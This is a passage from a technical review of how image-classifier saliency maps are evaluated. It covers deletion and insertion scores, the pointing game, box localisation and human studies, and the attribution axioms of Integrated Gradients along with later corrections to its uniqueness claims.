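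| SHAP | 2017 | Estimated Shapley values | Kernel SHAP as for LIME; DeepSHAP one DeepLIFT run per baseline |
| Meaningful perturbation | 2017 | Search for the smallest damaging mask | About 300 forward, 300 backward |
| Learned masker | 2017 | Second network that draws the mask | 1 forward through the masker, after training |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | 2017 | Backward pass with patterns learned from data | 1 forward, 1 backward, after estimating the patterns |
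| RISE | 2018 | Average probability over random masks | 4,000 to 8,000 forward |

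## The first comparisons: deleting pixels and pointing at objects, 2015 to 2018

The first quantitative comparisons of saliency methods used deletion tests and tests based on object annotations. People who had invented one of the methods also created most of the tests, and the tests ranked the methods in different orders.

### Deleting regions in order of importance

Bach and colleagues had tested LRP on images with two-valued pixels by flipping the pixels that the map ranked highest. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the idea to colour photographs. As far as they knew, nobody had yet asked how to measure the quality of a map objectively. Their procedure, region perturbation, has five steps:

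1. Compute the map for the class that the network predicts.
2. Divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, each covering 0.157 per cent of the image, and rank the squares by their scores in the map.
3. Replace every pixel in the top-ranked square with a random value.
4. Run the unchanged network on the altered image and record its output for the class.
5. Continue with the next square until 100 squares, or 15.7 per cent of the image, are gone.

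If the map ranks the squares well, the output falls quickly. Samek and colleagues measured the fall by the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, which is the average drop over all steps and images:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \big) \Big\rangle$$

Here $f$ is the network's output for the predicted class, $x^{(0)}$ is the original image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after *k* replacements, and $L$ is the number of replacements. The angle brackets stand for the average over all images. A larger area means a better map.

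The table shows a deletion curve with invented numbers. An image has five regions, and maps A and B rank them differently.

| Regions removed | Output with map A's order | Output with map B's order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For map A, the drops from 0.90 are 0, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85. They add up to 3.35, and dividing by six gives an AOPC of 0.56. Map B gets 0.38. Both curves end at 0.05 because none of the image is left by then. The test uses only the order of the regions, so two maps with very different values get the same AOPC if they rank the regions the same way.

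Samek and colleagues applied the test to two existing networks, one trained on ImageNet and one on MIT Places, a collection of scene photographs. They used 5,040 images from each of these two collections and from a second scene collection, SUN397, and repeated the random replacement ten times. They compared LRP, the deconvnet and the gradient map with a random ordering of the squares. LRP had the largest area on all three collections, and its epsilon rule did slightly better than the rule that separates positive and negative inputs. The deconvnet came second and clearly beat the random ordering. The gradient map came last of the three methods, and on SUN397 it did worse than the random ordering.

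Samek and colleagues suspected that the SUN397 images differed too much from the MIT Places photographs used to train the network, and that the derivatives therefore reflected a part of the function that training had not shaped properly. They also acknowledged that the gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, whereas the test replaces whole squares of pixels with arbitrary values. Their gradient map discarded the sign of each derivative, so it did not separate evidence for the class from evidence against it.

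All five researchers had helped to invent LRP. They argued that the test does not favour their method, because it assumes only that a good map ranks the pixels by relevance and does not use LRP's rule that relevance must add up. They thought their choice of networks put LRP at a slight disadvantage, because LRP treats an output of zero as complete uncertainty, but in a network trained to choose among many classes, the output that represents uncertainty may be positive.

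As a secondary criterion, they compared file sizes, because they considered a good map to be sparse and free of noise. The LRP maps averaged about 154 kilobytes as PNG files, compared with about 165 for the deconvnet maps and 180 for the gradient maps. But a sparse, noise-free map isn't necessarily faithful, and a completely blank map would have the smallest file.

The area depends on the network as well as the map. In another experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, Samek and colleagues computed the area at successive stages of training and found that it rose with the network's accuracy. Areas from different networks therefore cannot be compared directly.

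### Deletion and insertion curves

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) developed the idea into two scores. For the deletion score, a program sets a fixed number of the highest-ranked remaining pixels to zero at each step until every pixel is zero, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. The score is the area under this curve, and lower is better. In the invented example, each step removes a fifth of the image, which gives an area of 0.315 for map A and 0.525 for map B. For the insertion score, the program starts with a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in ranked order. A larger area is better for this score.

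The insertion score uses a blurred canvas because the outline of pixels added to a plain one can suggest an object. An oval patch, for example, may lead the network to classify the image as a balloon. Blur avoids such sharp outlines, and it raised the insertion scores of all methods. The deletion score uses a plain fill because blur works poorly there: a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings.

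Petsiuk and colleagues computed both scores on the ImageNet validation images.

| Method | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | VGG-16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with a sliding square | 0.1421 | 0.6618 | 0.1158 | 0.5917 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.1087 | 0.6149 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | 0.1014 | 0.6167 |
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | 0.0980 | 0.6663 |

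The four methods rank in the same order in every column, with RISE first. Its lead in deletion on VGG-16 is narrow, at 0.0034, and its own score had a standard deviation of 0.0025 over three runs. The comparison also favors RISE because RISE makes its maps by blacking out parts of the image, much as the deletion test does.

ResNet-50 has better insertion scores, but its deletion scores are worse in every row. Petsiuk and colleagues nevertheless described the values as better for ResNet-50, which they thought natural for the more accurate classifier.

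Deletion and insertion can also give the same ranking different scores when the evidence is redundant. In the saturated network that Shrikumar and colleagues used to introduce DeepLIFT, either input alone keeps the output at 1, so the output falls only at the second deletion but reaches 1 at the first insertion. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) defined the smallest destroying region, whose removal prevents a confident classification, and the smallest sufficient region, which allows one by itself. In their photograph of seals, part of one seal's face with its whiskers is enough for a confidence above 90 per cent, but destroying the classification requires removing a much larger region that covers the evidence for all the seals.

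### The pointing game

In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) tested maps against objects that people had marked. In their pointing game, the experimenter names an object present in the photograph, computes the map for that class and finds the map's highest point. The point counts as a hit if it lies on an object of that class, and as a miss otherwise. The accuracy for each class is the share of points that are hits, and the final score is the average over all classes.

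Zhang and colleagues used 4,952 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, where people had drawn boxes around the objects, and 40,137 from COCO, where people had traced the outlines. A point up to 15 pixels outside the marked region still counted as a hit, because CAM's maps are only seven cells across in the shorter dimension. Their baseline was to always point at the centre of the image. They also reported results for a difficult subset, in which the objects of the named class cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. The table gives their percentages for GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014.

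| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Deconvnet | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

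Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so pointing at the centre of a VOC image hits the object 69.5 per cent of the time. With one of the other networks, LRP scored 68.1 per cent on VOC, below this baseline. The contrastive version of excitation backpropagation, Zhang and colleagues' method, scored clearly higher than the other methods on both collections.

On the full VOC set, the gradient beats the deconvnet and the deconvnet beats LRP, the reverse of the order in Samek and colleagues' deletion test. The networks, images and method settings also differed, so the type of test may not explain the whole reversal.

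Petsiuk and colleagues later added RISE to the pointing game. With VGG-16 it reached 87.3 per cent on VOC, against 80.0 for the contrastive method. With ResNet-50 it came third, at 88.9 per cent, behind CAM at 90.6 and the contrastive method at 89.2. CAM and Grad-CAM have the same highest point on a network of this type, so Grad-CAM should also score higher than RISE in the pointing game. In the deletion and insertion tests on ResNet-50, RISE had scored better than Grad-CAM, but those tests used other images and differently trained weights.

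The pointing game only tests maps for objects that are present in the image, so a method can score well even if it marks an arbitrary region for an absent class. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore tested absent classes too. They computed maps for the network's top five predicted classes, and also counted a hit if the map for an absent class stayed below a threshold everywhere. On this version, Grad-CAM scored 70.58 per cent and contrastive excitation backpropagation scored 60.30 per cent.

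In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) tested their learned mask on the original pointing game with about 20,000 COCO images. They did not expect it to do well, because the region it finds may be only a small part of the object or something beside it. The mask scored 37.5 per cent, ahead of the gradient (36.4) but behind Grad-CAM (41.1), the contrastive method (51.0) and even simple occlusion with a square (44.5).

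### Drawing boxes from maps

In a localisation test, the map must show the whole extent of the object. The experimenter keeps the pixels of the map above some threshold, draws the tightest box around them and compares it with the annotated box. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The box counts as correct if this ratio exceeds 0.5. For example, a box that lies within the annotated box but covers only 40 per cent of it has a ratio of 0.4 and counts as an error.

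This rule penalises maps that mark only the most distinctive part of an object. Contrastive excitation backpropagation won the pointing game, but its boxes on ImageNet were wrong 57.0 per cent of the time, compared with 38.7 per cent for the plain version. Zhang and colleagues explain that the contrastive map usually highlights only the part that best separates the class from others. They recommend the plain version for finding the full extent of a dominant object.

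CAM was designed mainly for localisation, as the title of its paper, *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, suggests. Selvaraju and colleagues compared it with Grad-CAM on ImageNet. They kept all cells above 15 per cent of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. In this version of the contest, the network must also name the class correctly. The error for the network's first guess was 56.51 per cent for Grad-CAM, 57.20 for CAM, 61.12 for the gradient and 70.92 for contrastive excitation backpropagation. With five guesses allowed, CAM had a lower error than Grad-CAM, at 45.14 against 46.41 per cent.

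Grad-CAM's small lead on the first guess comes from classification, because the network rebuilt for CAM classifies fewer images correctly. Among correctly labelled images, the box was also right in about 62 per cent of cases for Grad-CAM and 64 per cent for CAM, calculated by dividing the rate of fully correct answers by the rate of correct labels.

The threshold affects the results too. Fong and Vedaldi tried three thresholding rules on about 50,000 ImageNet images with GoogLeNet, giving the correct label in advance. The first rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and keeps pixels above a fixed value. The second keeps the highest-valued pixels that together hold a chosen share of the map's total. The third keeps pixels above a multiple of the map's mean. Fong and Vedaldi tuned each rule for each method on separate images. The table gives the percentage of wrong boxes.

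| Method | Fixed value | Share of the total | Multiple of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 46.0 | 43.9 | 41.7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 50.2 | 47.0 | 42.0 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 46.1 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 |
| Occlusion | 51.2 | 49.4 | 48.6 |
| Learned mask | 44.0 | 43.1 | 43.2 |

The learned mask is the best of the six under the first rule but fourth under the third. Guided backpropagation improves by eight percentage points between the same two rules, although its maps are identical. A localisation score therefore measures both the map and the procedure for turning it into a box.

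Dabkowski and Gal added a baseline that ignores both the image and the network, a box in the centre of the image that covers half its area. It was wrong in 46.3 per cent of cases, a lower error rate than Grad-CAM and occlusion had under any of the three rules, and lower than the published rates for CAM (48.1 per cent) and LRP (57.8 per cent). The box does well because many ImageNet photographs show one large object in the middle.

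### A score for cropped images

Dabkowski and Gal also proposed a metric that brings the network back into the test. They cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the entire salient region, resize it to the network's input size and run the network on it. The saliency metric is

$$s(a, p) = \log(\tilde{a}) - \log(p), \qquad \tilde{a} = \max(a, 0.05)$$

where $a$ is the area of the rectangle as a fraction of the image and $p$ is the probability of the class for the cropped picture. Lower is better. The minimum of 0.05 stops tiny rectangles from dominating the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the crop covers a quarter of the image and the network still gives the class a probability of 0.8. The metric is then log 0.25 − log 0.8 = −1.16. If the probability drops to 0.2, the metric is 0.22, the same as for an uncropped image with a probability of 0.8. Cropping avoids artificial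 edges inside the picture, although resizing the crop can distort its proportions.

| Region | Wrong boxes, per cent | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated boxes | 0.0 | 0.284 |
| Whole image | 59.7 | 1.366 |
| Centre box | 46.3 | 0.645 |
| Gradient | 41.7 | 0.451 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 39.0 | 0.415 |
| Learned masker | 36.9 | 0.318 |

Dabkowski and Gal's masker comes closest to the annotated boxes in these results for GoogLeNet, but they had trained it to keep the class recognisable within a small region, which is almost what the metric measures. The metric also depends heavily on size. The centre box improves on the whole image by 0.721, and 0.693 of that comes from halving the area, since log 0.5 is −0.693. The metric ignores everything about a map except its bounding rectangle, so an accurate outline and four dots at the corners of the same rectangle would score equally.

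### Asking people which class a map shows

Selvaraju and colleagues ran a human study to test whether maps for different classes look different. They chose VOC images that contain exactly two annotated classes, such as a person and a horse, and made maps for each class with guided backpropagation, the deconvnet, and the combination of each with Grad-CAM. The networks were VGG-16 and the older AlexNet. The study covered 90 image-class pairs, or 360 maps. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw a map and chose which of the two classes it depicted. There were 43 workers, and each map received nine answers.

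With guided backpropagation, 44.44 per cent of the answers were correct. Guessing between two classes would give the right answer about half the time, so these maps gave the workers no usable information about the class. Guided Grad-CAM raised the figure to 61.23 per cent. The deconvnet scored 53.33 per cent alone and also 61.23 per cent when combined with Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues note that the deconvnet separated the classes better than guided backpropagation, although its pictures are less attractive.

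In a second study, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and AlexNet for images that both networks had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favoured VGG-16, the more accurate network. The average score was 1.00 for guided backpropagation maps and 1.27 for Guided Grad-CAM maps.

The first study tests for a property that a faithful map should usually have, since a network normally uses different evidence for different classes. But a program that ignored the network and traced the outline of the named object would also do very well. In the second study, people may have picked the better network for reasons unrelated to whether the maps reflect its reasoning, an objection that Jacovi and Goldberg later raised against tests of user performance in general.

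Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness separately, by comparing each map with an occlusion map of the same image. Over 2,510 VOC images, the average rank correlation was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for contrastive excitation backpropagation, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than all existing methods. Even the highest of these correlations is weak, though, and the occlusion maps themselves depend on the size and colour of the square.

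### Context as evidence

Boxes and outlines show where an object is. That is what the network should have used, which may differ from what it did use. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the network relies partly on the road to recognise the car, an accurate map will mark the road, and a test that uses a box around the car will give that map a lower score.

Fong and Vedaldi found such a case in a photograph labeled "chocolate sauce". Their mask marked the spoon on the plate more strongly than the jar full of sauce. When they hid each object by hand, hiding the spoon lowered the probability of "chocolate sauce" more than hiding the jar did. They then looked through ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce, and more of them seemed to contain spoons than jars. The map therefore probably showed correctly what the network relied on, even though a person would have pointed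 at the jar.

Zhang and colleagues report two failures in the pointing game. In one photograph the map for "sink" highlights the faucet, and in another the map for "skis" highlights the ski poles. They note that these objects often appear together, which may explain both failures, and describe the network's attention as falsely directed. But if the network learned to recognise sinks by their faucets, the map is correct and the network is at fault, though the pointing game still counts a miss.

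An uninformative map can also score well against annotations. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and the two animals almost none. Grad-CAM's maps for the cat and the dog still marked the right animals, and the researchers took this as a sign of robustness. The pointing game would count both maps as hits, but neither explains why the network classified the image as an airliner.

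Some later papers state this limit. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) notes that its pointing game results measure only localisation, not faithfulness. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) groups the pointing game and box tests as extrinsic measures, and treats deletion and insertion as more intrinsic ones. Other researchers used images with planted evidence to avoid relying on where people see the object.

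### Images unlike any in training

Deletion tests measure what the network responds to, but they do so on images unlike any in the training data, such as a photograph with a hundred squares of random colour. The output may fall because the deletion removed evidence the network was using, or only because the image is unfamiliar.

The fill can also add evidence. Dabkowski and Gal point out that painting a region green may suggest grass and so raise the probability of "giraffe". They also constructed a mask whose effect is almost invisible to people but stops the network from recognising a tabby cat. Fong and Vedaldi met the same problem when they searched for masks without enough constraints. For a photograph of a cup, the search produced elaborate swirls along the rim. For a picture with a pole, it produced sharp artificial patterns in the sky and left the pole in place. In both cases the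 network failed to recognise the masked image, but the mask did not show what the network had used to recognise the original.

These masks came from a search for a low output, so ordinary maps are less likely to trigger such extreme reactions. Samek and colleagues' random ordering is a partial control, because it damages the image by the same amount. It would be a complete control only if every ordering made the image equally unfamiliar. A map with one compact bright area produces a single large hole, while a noisy map scatters small squares across the picture, and a network may react differently to the two.

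Sundararajan and colleagues gave two objections to these tests as reasons for turning to axioms. Altered images may lower the score merely because they look unnatural, and an object's surroundings may contribute to the prediction. Hooker and colleagues kept the deletion test but retrained the network on the altered images so that they would no longer be unfamiliar to it.

### How far the scores agree

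In the early comparisons, methods tended to win the tests that their own inventors had designed, which is suspicious. LRP won its inventors' test, contrastive excitation backpropagation won the pointing game, RISE had the best deletion and insertion scores, and the learned masker came first on the saliency metric. This doesn't imply bad faith, because people who believe that a good map marks the smallest sufficient region will build both a method and a test around that idea. Fong and Vedaldi were an exception, since they published two tests that they expected their method to lose.

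Tomsett and colleagues later found that several popular measures of faithfulness correlate weakly with one another, according to the summary in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The method that ranks highest on one measure often ranks lowest on another, and some measures depend strongly on settings their inventors had not documented. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several different measures and reporting where the results differ.

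The fill is one such setting. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues, with theory and examples, that the ranking of methods by deletion and insertion depends heavily on what replaces the missing pixels. A statement such as "RISE beats Grad-CAM on deletion" is therefore incomplete unless it names the fill. Both scores are still used. *Learn to Rank* (2026) applies them to vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, and averages the results over black, average-coloured and blurred fills. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one fill, but it can hide cases where a method wins with one fill and loses with another.

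*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the most recent of these studies, offers a conceptual explanation. It rewrites eight published criteria in a common mathematical form and identifies three sources of disagreement among them. One is that researchers understand faithfulness differently. For example, the infidelity criterion requires attributions to predict how much the score changes with each alteration of the image. For faithfulness correlation, the summed attributions of a group of features need only correlate with the change in score when those features are replaced. Doubling every attribution would therefore ruin a good infidelity result but leave the faithfulness correlation unchanged. The deletion test is less strict than either because it uses only the order of the pixels.

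## Axioms for attribution, 2017

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed judging saliency methods by their mathematical properties instead of by altered photographs or hand-drawn boxes. They listed properties, or axioms, that any attribution should have, and used tiny networks to show that most existing methods lacked at least one. One counterexample proves that a method breaks an axiom, and a proof can show that it satisfies the axiom for every network and image. Several of the axioms come from economics, where researchers use them to divide the cost of a joint project among participants with different demands. In attribution, the inputs correspond to the participants, and the change in output from the baseline to the image corresponds to the cost.

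### Sensitivity(a)

Sensitivity(a) applies when the image and the baseline differ in only one input. If their outputs also differ, that input must receive a non-zero attribution. Gradients break this axiom because of saturation. Take a network with a single input,

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. The slope at $x = 2$ is 0, so the gradient and Gradient × Input both give 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline. Integrated Gradients averages the slope over the whole path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 along the first half and 0 along the second:

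$$R = (2 - 0)\int_0^1 f'(2\alpha)\, d\alpha = 2\left(\int_0^{1/2} 1\, d\alpha + \int_{1/2}^1 0\, d\alpha\right) = 1$$

This axiom is weak because it applies only when an image differs from the baseline in a single input, and nearly all photographs differ from a black baseline in thousands. Occlusion satisfies it, since covering the only input that differs restores the baseline output. But occlusion fails in the two-input network that Shrikumar and colleagues used to illustrate saturation.

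### Implementation invariance

Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give equal outputs for all inputs, even if they compute those outputs differently. Implementation invariance requires a method to give such networks equal attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that credit for an output should not depend on irrelevant details. A large network can often represent the same function with several sets of weights, and which set it learns may depend on the random starting point of training.

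Their example compares two networks with two inputs each:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

If $x_1$ is at least 1, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ both equal $x_1 - 1$, so the networks agree. If $x_1$ is below 1, the input to the outer ReLU is at most 0 in both networks, so both return 0. The networks are therefore equivalent, and both output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

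Integrated Gradients follows a path from the baseline to the input through the points $(3\alpha, \alpha)$, where the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1)$. The output stays at 0 until $\alpha = ½$, after which the derivatives are 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. The attributions are 3 × ½ × 1 = 1.5 and 1 × ½ × (−1) = −0.5. The calculation depends only on the function, not on how each network arranges it into units, so the attributions are the same for both networks.

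DeepLIFT's Rescale rule works through the units one at a time, multiplying contributions by the ratio of each unit's change in output to its change in input. In $f$, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the ratio is ½. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ contribute 3 and −1 to the change in that unit's input, so they receive 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the outer ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1. The input to the inner unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, a ratio of ⅔. The attributions are therefore 3 × ⅔ = 2 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. The threshold of 1 reduces the scores of both inputs in $f$, but only the score of $x_1$ in $g$.

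| Method | Attributions for *f* at (3, 1) | Attributions for *g* at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, sharing relevance among inputs only | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, giving the constant −1 its share | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Gradient × Input | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP breaks the axiom too, but whether it does depends on how it treats constants. If the constants receive no relevance, LRP gives the same results as DeepLIFT in this example. If they receive their share of the relevance, the epsilon rule (ignoring ε) reduces to Gradient × Input. The two networks then get equal attributions, but these add up to 2 instead of 1.

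DeepLIFT fails because ratios of differences do not always satisfy the chain rule that makes backpropagation work for derivatives. The paper illustrates this with a formula for a single chain of units, but the rule does hold in that case because the intermediate differences cancel. The rule fails when a unit combines several inputs, as in $f$ and $g$.

A network that subtracts $g$ from $f$ always returns 0, so neither input affects its output, yet DeepLIFT assigns them 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. But someone who wants to know how a network computes its output, and not only which function it computes, may find the difference between $f$ and $g$ informative.

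### Why guided backpropagation misses an input

On the same network, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation break Sensitivity(a) in a way that is specific to these two methods. With (3, 0) as the baseline and (3, 1) as the image, only $x_2$ differs, and the output of $f$ falls from 2 to 1. The backward pass starts with a signal of 1 at the output, passes through the outer ReLU, and reaches $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ through a weight of −1, which makes the signal −1. Both methods block negative signals at a ReLU, so $x_2$ receives 0 even though it alone changed the output.

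In this network, the signal passed back to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ is never positive, so both methods give $x_2$ an attribution of zero for every input. This failure is more serious than saturation, which affects gradients only where the function is flat. The ordinary gradient at (3, 1) gives $x_2$ the correct slope of −1.

### Completeness

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline. With $F$ for the network's output, $x$ for the image and $\bar{x}$ for the baseline, the proof for Integrated Gradients takes three steps. First, define the output along the straight path as a function of one variable:

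$$\varphi(\alpha) = F\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big)$$

Its derivative follows from the chain rule:

$$\varphi'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\, \frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of $\varphi'$ from 0 to 1 is $\varphi(1) - \varphi(0)$. Integrating each term of the sum separately gives

$$F(x) - F(\bar{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i$$

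The fundamental theorem of calculus has conditions, and ReLU networks have kinks where no derivative exists. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that continuity and a derivative at almost every point were enough, but Lerma and Lucas (2021) pointed out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that they are not. Cantor's staircase, for example, rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. Integrated Gradients would give it an attribution of 0, but Completeness requires 1.

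They proved the result under two stronger conditions. The function must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning its steepness has an upper limit, and must have derivatives at almost every point of the path. Common networks meet the first condition but not always the second. For example, with the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the whole path runs along the kink where $x_1 = x_2$, so Integrated Gradients is undefined.

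### The other axioms, and which methods satisfy them

Sensitivity(b), also called the dummy or null-player axiom, requires an attribution of zero for any input on which the function does not depend. Linearity requires the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks, $aF_1 + bF_2$, to be the same weighted sum of the attributions for $F_1$ and $F_2$. Symmetry preservation requires two inputs to receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes the function's output and they have equal values in both the image and the baseline.

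In the table, "no" means at least one counterexample exists. Several of the entries come from *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) and from Sundararajan and colleagues. The others follow from the definitions and from small examples like those above.

| Method | Sensitivity(a) | Sensitivity(b) | Implementation invariance | Completeness | Linearity | Symmetry |
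|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, with sign | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient × Input | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deconvnet, guided backpropagation | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact Shapley values, one baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

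In the table, DeepLIFT's "yes" for Linearity applies if the combined network contains the two original networks unchanged. The "yes" entries for Integrated Gradients hold only where the derivatives exist along the path. The table omits LRP because LRP's results depend on which rule is used and how constants are treated.

### The claim that Integrated Gradients is unique

Integrated Gradients belongs to a larger family called path methods. Instead of fading in the whole image evenly, a path method can change the inputs in any order and at any speed on the way from the baseline to the image. If $\gamma(\alpha)$ is the point it has reached at stage $\alpha$, the attribution is

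$$R_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\, \gamma_i'(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only ones that satisfy Implementation invariance, Sensitivity(b), Linearity and Completeness. They also claimed that Integrated Gradients, which takes the straight path, is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Together these claims would have made Integrated Gradients the natural choice for anyone who accepted the axioms, although Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that averages over several paths could satisfy them too. Both claims later turned out to be false as stated.

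For the first claim, they relied on the economist Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem on cost sharing. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed that the theorem does not carry over to neural networks. Friedman assumed that higher demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share, but a pixel can lower a network's output, and attributions can be negative. The theorem also covers only monotone paths, along which no input reverses direction.

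Their counterexample uses the function $F = x_1 x_2$, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0). The path goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), and then to (1, 0). The first leg contributes nothing because $x_1$ is still 0. On the second leg, $x_1$ rises while $x_2$ is 1, so the attribution to $x_1$ is 1. On the last leg, $x_2$ falls while $x_1$ is 1, so the attribution to $x_2$ is −1. The attributions (1, −1) add up to the correct total of 0, and the method satisfies all four axioms. But no monotone path, or average of such paths, can give a negative attribution here, because $F$ never falls when an input rises.

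A path with a detour is also a counterexample to the 2017 paper's remark that Completeness implies Sensitivity(a). On the same path, the output of $F = x_1(1 - x_2)$ rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and only $x_1$ differs between the two. But $x_1$ changes while $x_2$ is 1, when $x_1$ has no effect, so $x_1$ receives an attribution of 0 and $x_2$ receives 1. Lundstrom and colleagues note that the implication does hold for monotone paths.

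They repaired the first claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions when moving any input from its baseline value towards its value in the image never lowers the output. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with Completeness, Linearity and Sensitivity(b) are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. Another theorem extends the result to ReLU networks under some technical conditions.

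Lerma and Lucas refuted the second claim. Symmetry restricts the path only if two inputs have equal values in both the image and the baseline. Otherwise, the path may bend. For instance, a rule could change the inputs one after another, starting with those that have the smallest values in the image, and change inputs with equal values together. With a black baseline, this rule satisfies the definition of symmetry preservation, but it seldom follows a straight line. Lerma and Lucas used a different, curved path as their counterexample. They considered it artificial and saw no reason to abandon straight lines. *Guided Integrated Gradients*, also published in 2021, instead adapts the path to the network to reduce noise in the map, and includes an argument that the result preserves symmetry.

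### The repair of 2023

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then proved several correct versions of the uniqueness claim, each requiring at least one more axiom.

The version closest to the original adds affine scale invariance. For example, if a temperature input and its baseline are converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius and the model is adjusted to match, the attributions should stay the same. For a path method, this means that the path has the same shape for every image, apart from stretching and shifting. On the path from a baseline of all zeros to an input of all ones, symmetry requires every input to change at the same rate, so the path is straight. Stretching and shifting keep it straight, so the path is straight for every image and the method is Integrated Gradients. The rule that starts with the smallest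 values is not affine scale invariant, because a change of units can alter the order.

Three other versions do not assume a path at all:

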